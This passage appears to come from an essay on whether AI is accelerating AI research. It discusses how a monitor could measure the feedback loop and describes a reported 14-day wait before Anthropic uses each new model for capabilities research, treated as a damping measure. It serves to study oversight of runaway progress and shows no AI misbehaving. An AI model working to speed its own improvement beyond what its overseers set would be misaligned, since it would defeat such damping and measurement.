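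Even if AI caused the whole doubling, s·a might not exceed d. Suppose progress ran at speed 1 last year and speed 2 this year. AI may have given researchers a single large boost, after which the speed will stay at 2 or fall as ideas get harder to find. Or each improvement may produce a larger one, and next year's speed will be 4. The doubling so far is consistent with both. Davidson therefore treats the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. The doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but such a shortage could still develop later.

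To estimate the gain, a monitor would need to know how fast progress is with computing power and human staff held fixed, and whether that speed rises with each new model. Companies could get part of the answer by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams first and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. The comparison would miss benefits that spread between teams, and researchers might object to going without the best tool.

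Anthropic has made a similar test possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait is a damping measure that lengthens each round without changing the gain. If a new model arrives every 120 days, the wait makes each round at most 12% longer, and probably less, because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime.

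A fixed wait has a larger relative effect as the loop speeds up. If new models arrived every 28 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round by half, and no round that depended on the newest model could be shorter than two weeks. Anthropic could also compare its researchers' output just before and just after they get each model. Two weeks is too short to see the results of most research, but repeating the comparison over several models would show whether each one increases researchers' output more than the last.
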